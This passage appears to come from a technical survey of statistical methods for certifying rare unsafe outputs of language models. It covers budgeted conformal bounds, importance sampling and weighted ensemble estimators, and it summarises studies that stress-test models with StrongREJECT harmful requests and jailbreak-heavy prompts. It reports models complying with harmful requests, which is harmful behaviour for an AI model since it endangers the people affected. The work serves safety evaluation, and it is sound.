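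The ceiling also limits the largest weight. Davidov and colleagues prove this by induction, but there is a shorter argument. Let π_min be the smallest probability, which belongs to the prompt with the highest cost, f_max. If π_min is below 1, it equals k/√f_max. No prompt has a planned cost above k√f_max, which is f_max × π_min and so at most M × π_min. The n planned costs add up to B, so B ≤ nM × π_min. The weight cap is therefore

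γ = max(nM/B, 1).

In the example this is 6.9. The equal-shares rule reaches the cap, while the largest Optimised weight is 4.

The budget holds only on average, because the prompts that get a run are chosen at random. With 45,000 prompts, a limit of 1,000 outputs per run and a selection probability of 0.1, the standard deviation of the planned total is only 1.4% of its mean. The actual total is lower than planned because runs stop at the first unsafe output. If the predictor is accurate and τ_prior is 0.56, an untrimmed run uses 68% of its limit on average. An evaluator could replace fᵢ in the budget constraint with the predicted length of the run and follow more prompts within the same budget. The bounds would remain valid, since the probabilities would still depend only on the prompts.

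### When prompts have different miscoverage

Minimising the average weight minimises the variance only if all prompts have the same probability of failing before their proposed bound. If that probability is mᵢ for prompt i, the part of the variance that depends on the allocation is proportional to Σ mᵢ/πᵢ. Minimising this sum under the same budget gives mᵢ/πᵢ² proportional to fᵢ, and so

πᵢ = min(1, k√(mᵢ/fᵢ)).

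This formula is close to Neyman allocation, which distributes samples across groups in proportion to their variability (Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction*), but it also accounts for how much of the budget a sample from each prompt uses.

Suppose half the prompts have a 16% chance of failing before their bound and the other half have a 1% chance. Sampling a prompt takes 1,000 generations, and the budget averages 100 generations per prompt. The Optimised rule gives every prompt a sampling probability of 0.1 and a weight of 10. The variance-minimising probabilities are 0.16 for the first half and 0.04 for the second, with weights of 6.25 and 25. They raise the average weight from 10 to 15.6 but reduce the variance by 27%.

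An evaluator does not know mᵢ before sampling. Without trimming, an accurate predictor has miscoverage τ at level τ for every prompt, so equal miscoverage is a natural starting assumption. Trimming makes this assumption false even for a perfect predictor, because a prompt's miscoverage is below τ when M shortens its bound.

The evaluator could instead use estimates of mᵢ from the training data. Errors in these estimates would not bias α̂, because the weights would still match the actual sampling probabilities. But if the evaluator wrongly judged a prompt to be almost perfectly safe, its sampling probability would be tiny, and a single failure on that prompt could dominate α̂. Setting a minimum sampling probability would prevent this and limit the weight cap γ.

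### The weight cap and the size of the bounds

No calibrated bound can exceed M, and M = γB/n whenever γ is above 1. With an average budget of 1,000 generations per prompt and γ = 10, no prompt's bound can exceed 10,000, however safe the prompt is. The evaluator can raise this limit by sampling more generations or by accepting larger weights.

Davidov and colleagues varied γ in simulations with an average budget of 1,000. As γ increased, the bounds rose and coverage varied more from run to run. The Optimised rule at γ = 100 gave much higher bounds than the Trimmed rule at γ = 10, with about the same variance.

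The worst-case guarantee deteriorates faster than these simulations suggest. With 45,000 calibration prompts, 90% target coverage and δ = 0.05, the coverage theorem as printed guarantees nothing at γ = 100, because it subtracts more than 100 percentage points from the target. The mean-square version of the bound subtracts 1.3 points at γ = 10 and 4.4 at γ = 100.

### Synthetic prompts

The main simulation by Davidov and colleagues used 100,000 artificial prompts, each with a known unsafe-event rate and ten numerical features. The rate was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ for 90% of the prompts and between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for the rest, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. They used 45,000 prompts for training, 45,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing.

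They generated 500 outputs for each training prompt and trained a small neural network to predict the rate from the features. At these rates, about 85% of training prompts would produce no unsafe output in 500 attempts, so the network had little to learn from. The 22.5 million training outputs do not count towards B.

The researchers knew the true rates, so they could calculate each test prompt's coverage exactly. They repeated the calibration 20 times with new limits and outputs but the same data split, using γ = 10 for the Trimmed and Optimised rules. They also restricted Naive, which often returned trivial bounds, to searching levels up to τ_prior. They plot the results but don't provide a table.

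| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Spread across runs | Size of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | Not valid | None, since it uses no calibration data | Does not change with the budget |
| Naive | Far too low at small budgets, too high at larger ones | Larger than Optimised | Too high at small budgets, too low at larger ones |
| Basic | Near 90% at medium and large budgets | High | Higher than Trimmed and Optimised |
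| Trimmed | Nearly 90% at every budget | Larger than Optimised | Rises with the budget |
| Optimised | About 90% at every budget | Smallest | Rises with the budget |

Naive can fail this badly even though its α̂ is unbiased. With an average budget of 10, a prompt's limit reaches 500 generations with probability about 10⁻²³. In practice no prompt gets a limit that high, so α̂ is 0 for bounds that long and they pass the test. α̂ is correct on average only because, in an almost impossible run, one failure would carry a weight of about 10²³. The coverage theorem does not help, because a weight cap that large makes its guarantee empty.

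The spread in the table does not include random variation from the choice of calibration prompts. To check its effect, Davidov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 different splits into calibration and test data, and the results closely matched the originals. The Optimised rule also met its target at other coverage levels.

Two further comparisons, with ordinary conformal calibration on an unlimited budget and with an oracle that knows the true quantiles, show the effect of limiting the budget. Coverage varied less with the unlimited-budget calibration than with any of the budgeted methods. Davidov and colleagues report that, as the budget grows, the Optimised bounds become comparable in size to those from both comparison methods.

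The average bound is a crude way to compare a method with the oracle, because the safest prompts dominate the average. The true 10% quantile averages about 41,000 generations for the safest tenth of prompts and 410 for the rest, or about 4,500 overall. With 1,200 generations per prompt and γ = 10, M is 12,000. Even a perfect predictor would then have an average bound of only about 1,600 at 90% coverage, roughly a third of the oracle's, although its bounds for the riskier prompts would be about as high as the oracle's.

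### RealToxicityPrompts

The experiment with a real model used the 99,442 sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset designed to measure toxic output. Davidov and colleagues gave the first half of each sentence to Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, to complete. They counted a completion as unsafe if Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored it above 0.5.

They used half of the prompts for training, a tenth for validation, and a fifth each for calibration and testing. They trained ModernBERT, a text model, to predict each prompt's unsafe-event rate. Training used about 24.9 million of the experiment's roughly 30 million generations, at 500 for each of 49,721 prompts, so a better calibration rule can reduce only a small part of the total.

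The true rates were unknown here, so the researchers measured coverage by sampling from the test prompts. They drew as many generations as the bound required, up to 2,400 per prompt. They set γ = 2, which made M twice the average budget. M never exceeded 2,400, so they could check every Optimised bound directly.

Naive and uncalibrated bounds could exceed 2,400 generations. If a prompt with such a bound produced no unsafe output in 2,400 generations, the researchers could not tell whether the bound held. They therefore calculated a range for coverage, counting these cases as failures for the lower end and successes for the upper end. For example, if 80 of 1,000 prompts produced an unsafe output before their bound and another 100 were undecided, coverage would be between 82% and 92%.

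Across five runs on one split of the data, the Optimised rule had coverage close to 90% with little spread at every budget. Naive was invalid and highly variable at small budgets. The uncalibrated predictor had coverage above 90%, and its bounds were unnecessarily low. The Optimised bounds rose with the budget, overtaking the uncalibrated ones and approaching Naive's. Part of this increase is automatic, because the highest possible bound was 20 with an average budget of 10 generations and 2,400 with an average budget of 1,200.

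The experiment did not include the Basic or Trimmed rules, so it does not show how much the square-root rule contributed. With γ = 2, the weights under both Trimmed and Optimised lie between 1 and 2, which limits how much the two sets of weights can differ. A standard deviation from five runs is also imprecise, and it again excludes variation from the choice of calibration prompts.

The methods also used different amounts of computing. At 1,200 generations per prompt, calibration on four GPUs took about 1.8 hours with the Optimised rule and 0.9 hours with Naive. The researchers' implementation of Naive skips any run that would stop too early to contribute, so it uses much less than its nominal budget.

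### What larger models could change

The coverage theorem applies to a language model of any size, but how useful its bounds are depends on the predictor and on how rare failures are. Llama 3.2 1B is a base model, so it lacks the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Davidov and colleagues say that a prompt to a well-aligned model might need around 10⁸ generations before an unsafe output becomes likely.

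If every prompt had a rate of 10⁻⁸, the 24.9 million training generations would contain 0.25 unsafe outputs on average, so the predictor would have almost nothing to learn from. If it correctly predicted very low rates, every fᵢ would equal M and every prompt would get the same probability. Calibration would almost certainly find no failures and give every prompt a bound of M. At the largest budget in the experiment, M is 2,400 generations, while the true 10% quantile would be about 10.5 million. The bound would be valid, but neither the predictor nor the allocation rule would have improved it.

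Detoxify labelled the training, calibration and test outputs, so the measured coverage gives no information about how often its labels disagree with those of human judges. Toxic sentence completions are also a narrow kind of harm, and the results may not apply to leaked personal data or dangerous instructions.

No one appears to have published a replication of the allocation experiment on a larger model. The closest extension is *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), which applies budget allocation to AI agents. It models the number of interactions until an event of interest and treats runs that stop early as censored.

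*Time-To-Inconsistency* fits Cox regressions, random survival forests and other survival models to the time until a language model's answers become inconsistent, using 36,951 turns of conversation from nine models. It is evidence that survival models can describe the behaviour of larger systems, but it studies inconsistency rather than unsafe events and does not test how to divide a sampling budget.

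In a related problem, Zheng and Zhu build prediction sets from several samples of a generative model and let the number of samples vary with the input. Compared with using a fixed number at the same average budget, this made the sets about 12% smaller on synthetic data and 37% smaller on taxi routes in Porto. Their method can add samples one at a time, and each one helps less than the last. For a time bound, however, a run that stops short of the bound without a failure contributes nothing at that level, so the Optimised rule varies the chance of a full run instead of its length.

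## Importance-sampled estimates of rare harmful outputs

Suppose a language model gives an unsafe answer to a certain prompt once in a hundred million generations. An evaluator who draws n samples directly from the model will almost certainly see no failures, and can conclude only that the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With importance sampling, the evaluator instead samples from an altered version of the model, called the proposal, that fails much more often, and weights each output to correct for the alteration. These weights apply to the different outputs that a single prompt can receive, whereas weighted conformal prediction applies such weights to prompts.

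### Two estimators

Let P(y) be the probability that the model answers the prompt with output y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal does. The importance weight is w(y) = P(y)/Q(y). Let h(y) be 1 if the audit function labels y unsafe and 0 otherwise. From n proposal outputs, the ordinary estimator of the prompt's unsafe-event rate p is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ).

This estimator is unbiased because the proposal's probabilities cancel. Summing over all possible outputs,

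Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y) = Σ P(y) h(y) = p.

The cancellation works only if the proposal can produce every unsafe output that the model can. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this estimator to chat models. Their method requires access to the model's weights to build the proposal and compute the two probabilities.

Suppose p is 0.0001 and half of the proposal's outputs are unsafe, with each unsafe output making up the same share of the unsafe total as in direct sampling. Each unsafe output then has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 draws will be unsafe, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of 4.5% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 5 million generations for the same precision, and 500 direct generations would contain no unsafe output 95% of the time.

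In general, the variance of p̂ is

p(w̄ − p)/n,

where w̄ is the average weight of the unsafe outputs that the model itself produces. Direct sampling is the case where every weight is 1, so a proposal helps only if w̄ is below 1. The ideal proposal would produce nothing but unsafe outputs, in the model's own proportions. Every weight would then equal p and the variance would be zero, but building such a proposal would require knowing the answer already. A proposal that rarely produces the model's most common failures can have a w̄ far above 1, which makes it worse than no proposal at all.

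Sometimes the evaluator knows the weights only up to a common factor, as with weights from a classifier. The self-normalised estimator removes that factor by dividing by the total weight:

p̃ = Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ) / Σ w(yᵢ).

This estimator always lies between 0 and 1, but it is biased. With a single draw the weight cancels, and p̃ is 1 if the output is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Its average is then the proposal's failure rate, 0.5 in the example, instead of 0.0001. For larger n, the bias is approximately

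−(1/n) × (E[w²h] − p E[w²]),

and the variance is approximately E[w²(h − p)²]/n, with both averages taken over the proposal. At 500 draws in the example, the bias is only +0.4% of the true rate, but the standard error is 8.9%, twice that of the ordinary estimator. The increase comes from the harmless outputs, whose weights affect the denominator. A proposal that produced only unsafe outputs would be ideal for the ordinary estimator and useless for this one, since p̃ would always be 1.

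### Lower bounds need almost no assumptions

Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. Since p̂ is never negative and has mean p, it follows that

p ≥ δ × p̂ with probability at least 1 − δ.

An estimate of 0.0001 therefore gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.000005 on the rate. The bound holds for any sample size and any proposal, however extreme the weights. It holds even if the proposal cannot produce some of the unsafe outputs, because the mean of p̂ is then below p, which makes the bound more conservative. The guarantee does not cover the self-normalised estimator, because its mean can exceed p.

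The evaluator can reduce this factor-of-20 loss by splitting the run into k independent batches. The probability that all k batch estimates exceed p by a factor of δ^(−1/k) is at most δ, so with confidence 1 − δ, p is at least δ^(1/k) times the smallest estimate. With five batches and 95% confidence, δ^(1/k) is 0.55.

A better option is to choose a ceiling before sampling and reduce any larger weight to it. This can only lower the mean of the estimate, so a valid lower bound on the new mean is also a lower bound on p. Every term is between zero and the ceiling, which allows much sharper inequalities. With 10,000 draws from the proposal in the example, a ceiling of 0.001 and an estimate of 0.0001, the empirical Bernstein inequality, derived below, gives a lower bound of about 0.000096.

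Reducing large weights does not give an upper bound on p, because it may remove most of the true rate from the estimate. Safety evaluators usually want an upper bound, since calling a model safe enough means claiming that its failure rate is no higher than some number.

### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose the true rate is 0.0011. Failures that the proposal produces half of the time, as before, contribute 0.0001. The other 0.001 comes from a different kind of failure, which the proposal produces once in a million draws. For example, the proposal might comply openly with harmful requests, while the model more often refuses at first and then gives the instructions anyway.

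With 10,000 draws, the evaluator misses the second kind entirely with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or 99%. When that happens, the estimate is about 0.0001, and the standard error calculated from the sample is 0.000001. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.000098 to 0.000102, but the true rate is eleven times higher than the estimate.

In the other 1% of runs, an output of the second kind appears with weight 0.001/10⁻⁶ = 1,000 and adds 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 to the estimate, making it about 90 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, because averaging over both cases gives the true rate of 0.0011. But the true standard deviation of p̂ is 0.01, ten thousand times the reported standard error. Direct sampling would have done far better here, because 10,000 generations from the model itself would contain 11 failures on average.

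The problem cannot be detected from a typical sample, because the observed failures all have equal weights and the effective sample size does not account for outputs that never appeared. A model whose true rate is 0.0001 would produce the same data. An upper bound that covers both models must therefore use information outside the sample, such as a cap on the weights or on their mean square.

Liu, Didier and colleagues produced this kind of error in an experiment for *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). They used proposals aimed at a small model's most toxic stories, defined as those with a classifier score of at least 5. At that threshold, the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method differed from the direct-sampling rate by only 3%. When they lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples, the method gave a rate of 0.00012, compared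 with 0.00029 from direct sampling. The proposal had concentrated on the original event and seldom produced the milder stories that the wider definition added.

### Upper bounds from a weight cap

Suppose the evaluator knows that no unsafe output has a weight above γ. Each term w(yᵢ)h(yᵢ) then lies between 0 and γ, so the simplest margin for weighted calibration data, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, applies here too. With probability at least 1 − δ,

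p ≤ p̂ + γ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed spread of the terms. Its derivation starts from Bernstein's inequality, in which the margin is σ√(2L/n) + γL/(3n), where σ is the true standard deviation of a single term and L is ln(1/δ). The evaluator does not know σ, but a second inequality limits it to at most s + γ√(2L/(n − 1)), where s is the sample standard deviation. Each inequality can fail, so the evaluator allows each half of δ, which changes L to ln(2/δ). Substituting the second into the first and rounding n down to n − 1 gives

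p ≤ p̂ + s √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7γ ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

A third bound adapts the mean-square argument for time bounds. The mean square of a term is at most γp, so the probability that p̂ falls short of p by at least Δ is no more than exp(−nΔ²/(2γp)). With c = γ ln(1/δ)/n, solving for p gives

p ≤ p̂ + c + √(c² + 2cp̂).

For example, an evaluator might have an estimate of 0.0001 from 10,000 draws, with the same small sample spread as before, and know that no weight exceeds 10.

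| Method | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.12 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0087 |
| Mean-square version | 0.0062 |

All three are far above the estimate. In the empirical Bernstein bound, the part that depends on the observed spread contributes only 0.000003, and nearly all the rest comes from the cap.

Better inequalities could not remove this gap. If no weight exceeds γ, the proposal produces unsafe outputs with probability at least p/γ. When an evaluator sees none in n draws, the rule of three bounds p/γ by 3/n at 95% confidence, so p ≤ 3γ/n, which is 0.003 here. Some dependence on γ is unavoidable, because a kind of failure with weight γ and a total rate just below 3γ/n would be missing from the sample more than 5% of the time.

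A bound on the mean square E[w²h] can replace the cap. If the evaluator knows that E[w²h] is at most m, then p ≤ p̂ + √(2m ln(1/δ)/n). Estimating m from the sample would invalidate the guarantee, because the sample mean square can be far too small. In the missed-failure example it is about 0.00000002, while the true value is 1.

### Mixing in the model's own outputs

An evaluator can cap the importance weights by drawing some of the samples from the model itself. In this method, called a defensive mixture, the evaluator draws each sample from the model with probability ε and from the altered version otherwise. The mixture produces y with probability εP(y) + (1 − ε)Q(y), which is at least εP(y), so no weight can exceed 1/ε. The evaluator computes each weight from the mixture's probability, whichever source the output came from.

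With ε = 0.1 in the missed-failure example, about 1,000 of the 10,000 draws come from the model, and on average one of these shows the second kind of failure. That failure has a weight of about 10 instead of 1,000. The evaluator still misses this kind of failure 36% of the time, but the bounds for γ = 10 then apply, and all of them exceed the true rate of 0.0011.

This safeguard also limits what the evaluator can certify. Substituting γ = 1/ε into 3γ/n gives 3/(εn), where εn is the expected number of draws from the model. The best possible upper bound is therefore about the same as if the evaluator had used only those draws. Certifying a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million draws from the model, as it does without a proposal. If a tenth of the draws come from the model, the evaluator needs 30 million in total.

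Mixtures narrow the interval around a rate well above this limit. For a rate of 0.0001 and 10 million draws, half of them from the model, the empirical Bernstein margin is about 0.0000019, compared with about 0.0000052 for direct sampling with the same number of draws.

The mixing must apply to whole outputs. Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token. If the original model has a share of 0.5 at each token, a single token can contribute a factor of up to 2 to the weight, and 100 tokens can contribute up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Their method can also return to the original model after a chosen number of tokens, and doing so after ten would reduce the cap to 1,024. Mixing at every token ensures that the proposal can produce every output the original model can, but it gives no useful upper bound on the weight for long answers.

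### What four studies from 2026 established

In 2026, researchers published several methods for estimating very small failure rates of language models. Angell et al. and Liu et al. fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling produces a harmful answer. Two other studies draw the prompts at random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses only the model's responses.

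| Study | Unbiased | Consistent as samples grow | Finite-sample interval for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Yes, by the cancellation above | Stated without proof | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Proved | Proved, with a normal approximation for large samples | None |
| Parulekar and Liu | Only if a fitted distribution is correct and the sampling exact | Not proved | None |
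| Eshra and colleagues | Not proved | Not proved | None |

#### Tail risks in output distributions

Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They first sampled 10,000 responses to each request. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but with 74% of them at least once in the 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the corresponding shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

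They then used a tenth of the requests to choose, for each model, the proposal expected to give the lowest variance. Importance-sampled estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples. They therefore claim that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In a second test, on sycophancy and hallucination, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

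The reference values are too imprecise to confirm the smallest estimates. A reference rate of 0.0001 means one harmful answer in 10,000, and the exact 95% interval for that result runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056. The researchers also left out requests with no harmful answers among the 10,000. A request with a true rate of 0.00001 therefore enters the comparison only if it produces a harmful answer, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high.

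Some estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. Direct sampling cannot check a number that small, and a proposal distribution that misses the model's usual way of failing would also produce a very low estimate. Across 25 versions of the request with the same meaning, the highest estimate was 0.0015. A very low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the request in general, even if the estimate is accurate.

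#### Weighted ensemble sampling

The method of Liu and colleagues draws every token from the original model and saves effort by copying partial answers that look likely to become harmful. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with weight 0.01, and 4 of them look likely to become harmful. The evaluator draws 50 copies from those 4 and 50 from the other 96, choosing in proportion to weight within each group. Copies from the first group share its total weight of 0.04, so each has weight 0.04/50 = 0.0008. Each copy from the second group has weight 0.96/50 = 0.0192. If 5 copies from the first group end up harmful and none from the second do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004.

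Copying preserves each group's total weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the evaluator misjudges which answers are promising. Misjudging them only increases the variance. If M groups get equal numbers of copies, no copy can weigh more than M times as much as a direct sample would. This limits how much a failure that looks harmless until the end can affect the estimate. But the bounds above do not apply, because copies of the same partial answer are not independent. An evaluator could treat complete runs as independent observations between 0 and 1, but with 40 runs Hoeffding's margin is 19 percentage points.

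The main comparison used a 33-million-parameter model that wrote toxic stories from one opening at a rate of 0.0000124, estimated from about a million direct samples. Only 13 of those samples were toxic, so the standard error of this reference rate is about 28% of its value. Each method used 14,336 samples in each of 40 runs.

| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation across runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
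|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best variant | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.2 |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.6 |

The last column is the variance of direct sampling divided by the variance of the method. Liu and colleagues report this ratio only for their own variants, but the same calculation gives 0.6 for the method of Angell and colleagues, so it did worse than direct sampling. That is far from a 10- to 20-fold saving, but the result comes from one story opening and a very small model, and the developers of a competing method ran the test. The best weighted-ensemble variants had mean errors of 1% to 4%. Errors that small are partly luck, because a mean over 40 runs with this much variation has a standard error of about 26%.

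They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on StrongREJECT requests, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. The reference rates for three categories of harm were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The weighted ensemble's errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. Direct sampling would have been at least as precise as the weighted ensemble at the two higher rates, but at 0.25% the weighted ensemble's estimates varied clearly less across runs.

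#### Rare events in activation space

Parulekar and Liu estimated how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and prompts made of independently drawn tokens. The reference rates, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, came from earlier work with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples. Even with that many samples, a rate of 10⁻⁹ yields only about four events, so the standard error is about 48% of the rate.

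Earlier importance-sampling methods searched for prompts that trigger a given token. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and estimated the rate as exactly zero. This is a clear case of the missed-failure problem, since the true rates were known to be positive.

The researchers' alternative fits a probability distribution to the model's activations and splits the rare event into stages with rising thresholds. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to triggering the token and makes varied copies of them. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The fitted distribution can be wrong in the tails, and some activations may not correspond to any real prompt. The researchers describe the result as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

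The ranking of methods depended on the cost of underestimates. To compare estimates that include zeros, the researchers designed a penalty for reporting r when the true rate is p:

∫ (t − p)(t + κ)^(−a) dt, from t = p to t = r.

The small constant κ keeps the penalty finite at r = 0, and a sets the relative weight of underestimates and overestimates. At a = 1.5, tenfold underestimates and overestimates are penalized about equally. At a = 2, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is nearly five times that for a tenfold overestimate. The new method had the lowest penalty at a = 1.5 for the one-layer and four-layer models, and about tied with an older activation method for the two-layer model. The older method tends to overestimate rare events, and it did better than the new method at a = 2. An evaluator who mainly fears declaring a dangerous model safe might prefer the older method, although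 its estimates are not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

#### Behavioural tails in black-box models

Eshra and colleagues also work in stages, but they search over prompts. A smaller language model helps define a fixed distribution of random token strings, and they score each string by the severity of the response it produces. Starting with 1,000 strings, the method keeps the most severe tenth and generates 900 related strings that also meet the severity cutoff for that tenth. It repeats this until at least a tenth of the strings reach the target severity.

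The method was applied to ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The behaviours were responses of at least 20,000 tokens and, for the open models, extreme repetition. These waste computing resources but need not contain harmful content. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three stages each kept a tenth of the strings, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335, based on 3,700 responses. If the related strings were as informative as independent ones, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 responses to match that precision. Related strings are less informative than independent ones, so the method saves fewer responses than this comparison suggests.

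In four configurations, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of rates in those tests. A single run may not reveal some of the method's errors. The estimate omits a kind of failure if the search cannot reach it from any of the first 1,000 strings. The estimate can also be up to ten times too low if most strings have the same severity score, because nearly all of them may pass a threshold while the formula still uses one tenth as the fraction that passed. In one configuration, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two stages in a row, and the researchers gave no estimate.

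The main calculation assumes that the same prompt always gets the same response. The open models met this condition, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their providers' default random sampling. Changing the smaller model that defines the prompts also altered some results by up to about 100 times, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading any of the estimates as the rate in deployment.

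## Samples that are both censored and importance-weighted

In many stress tests, the evaluator draws prompts from a distribution Q that contains more jailbreaks than ordinary use does, and most runs stop before an unsafe output appears. The evaluator wants to make a claim about deployment, where prompts come from another distribution, P. Davidov and colleagues assume that calibration prompts and new prompts come from the same distribution, and they list distribution shift as a limitation.

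No published theorem appears to give a PAC guarantee for samples that are both censored and importance-weighted. The results below for known weights are therefore derived here from published ones, except where a source is named.

### Multiplying the two weights

Let r(x) = P(x)/Q(x) be the importance weight of prompt x, and let w_τ(x) be its inverse-censoring weight at level τ. The evaluator multiplies them to estimate miscoverage in deployment:

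α̂_P(τ) = (1/n) × Σ r(Xᵢ) w_τ(Xᵢ) × 1{Tᵢ < q̂_τ(Xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ}.

Let m(x) be the probability that prompt x fails before its proposed bound. Because C and T are independent given the prompt, the inverse-censoring weight cancels the probability of a long enough limit, and each term has mean r(Xᵢ)m(Xᵢ) given its prompt. Averaging over stress-test prompts then gives

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × m(x) = Σ P(x) m(x),

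which is the true miscoverage in deployment. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of prompts and any quantile model.

Suppose, as before, that jailbreaks make up half of 1,000 stress-test prompts but a tenth of deployment prompts, so r is 0.2 for jailbreaks and 1.8 for ordinary prompts. The evaluator follows every jailbreak to its proposed bound, but only a random quarter of the ordinary prompts. If 20% of jailbreaks and 4% of ordinary prompts fail before their bounds, the evaluator expects to see 100 jailbreak failures and 5 ordinary ones. The true miscoverage in deployment is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%.

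| Weights used | Estimated miscoverage |
|---|---|
| Neither | (100 + 5)/1,000 = 10.5% |
| Prompt weights only | (100 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.8)/1,000 = 2.9% |
| Censoring weights only | (100 × 1 + 5 × 4)/1,000 = 12.0% |
| Both | (100 × 0.2 + 5 × 7.2)/1,000 = 5.6% |

The proof needs overlap for both weights. Every deployment prompt that can fail before its bound must be possible under Q and have some chance of a limit long enough to observe the failure. If the stress test could never include prompts that make up 2% of deployment, the estimate could be up to 2 percentage points too low. The limits need not resemble anything in deployment, because only the distribution of T given the prompt has to be the same in the stress test and in deployment.

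A marginal guarantee is even easier to obtain. Candès and colleagues treat the effect of a fixed cutoff c₀ as a covariate shift, so a shift in prompts adds a second factor to the weight. An evaluator who keeps the prompts with C ≥ c₀ and gives each the weight r(x)/P(C ≥ c₀ | x) can apply weighted conformal prediction directly. If the weights are correct, coverage in deployment is at least 1 − α at any sample size.

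### How the weight caps combine

Let R be the largest prompt weight, γ the largest censoring weight, and Γ the largest product of the two weights for any single prompt. If some prompt has both weights R and γ, then Γ = Rγ, so R = 5 and γ = 10 would give Γ = 50.

The proof for known censoring weights still works, because true miscoverage in deployment also never falls as τ rises. Each term now lies between 0 and Γ, and its mean given the prompt lies between 0 and R. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to the terms and then to their means gives a margin of

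Δ = √((Γ² + R²) × ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

When Γ = Rγ, this is exactly R times the margin without prompt shift. The mean-square version becomes

Δ² = 2(Γ + R)(α + Δ) × ln(1/δ)/n,

because the mean square of a term is at most Γ times its mean. With 45,000 calibration prompts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Weights | Largest product Γ | Hoeffding's lemma | Mean-square version |
|---|---|---|---|
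| No prompt shift, censoring cap 10 | 10 | 5.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Prompt cap 5, censoring cap 10 | 50 | 29.0 points | 3.1 points |

Putting 50 into the formula that Davidov and colleagues printed would subtract 57.7 points from the target. The evaluator would need 25 times as many prompts to return to the margins in the first row with Hoeffding's lemma, but only five times as many with the mean-square version.

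### Dividing the budget under prompt shift

An evaluator who knows r before sampling can keep the caps from multiplying. Suppose, as in the Optimised rule, that prompt i gets a full run of fᵢ generations with probability πᵢ and otherwise none. Given the prompts, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n²) × Σ rᵢ²(mᵢ/πᵢ − mᵢ²).

If every prompt has the same miscoverage, the evaluator should minimise Σ rᵢ²/πᵢ subject to Σ fᵢπᵢ ≤ B. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero makes rᵢ²/πᵢ² proportional to fᵢ, so

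πᵢ = min(1, k rᵢ/√fᵢ),

where k is the value that uses the whole budget. The square-root rule is the special case in which every rᵢ is 1. If miscoverage differs between prompts, rᵢ√(mᵢ/fᵢ) replaces rᵢ/√fᵢ.

Suppose a full run takes 400 generations for every prompt in the jailbreak example, and the budget averages 100 per prompt. The square-root rule selects a quarter of the prompts of each kind for a full run. The new rule selects 5% of jailbreaks and 45% of ordinary prompts, which reduces the average of rᵢ²/πᵢ from 6.56 to 4, or by 39%. This gives about 25 jailbreaks and 225 ordinary prompts, the same mix as in deployment. When all full runs take the same number of generations and no prompt is certain to be selected, the new rule amounts to rejection sampling, carried out before the evaluator runs any generations.

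The rule also limits the product of the weights. If πᵢ is below 1, the product rᵢ/πᵢ equals √fᵢ/k. Since no run is longer than M, the budget B is at most k√M × Σ rᵢ. Therefore

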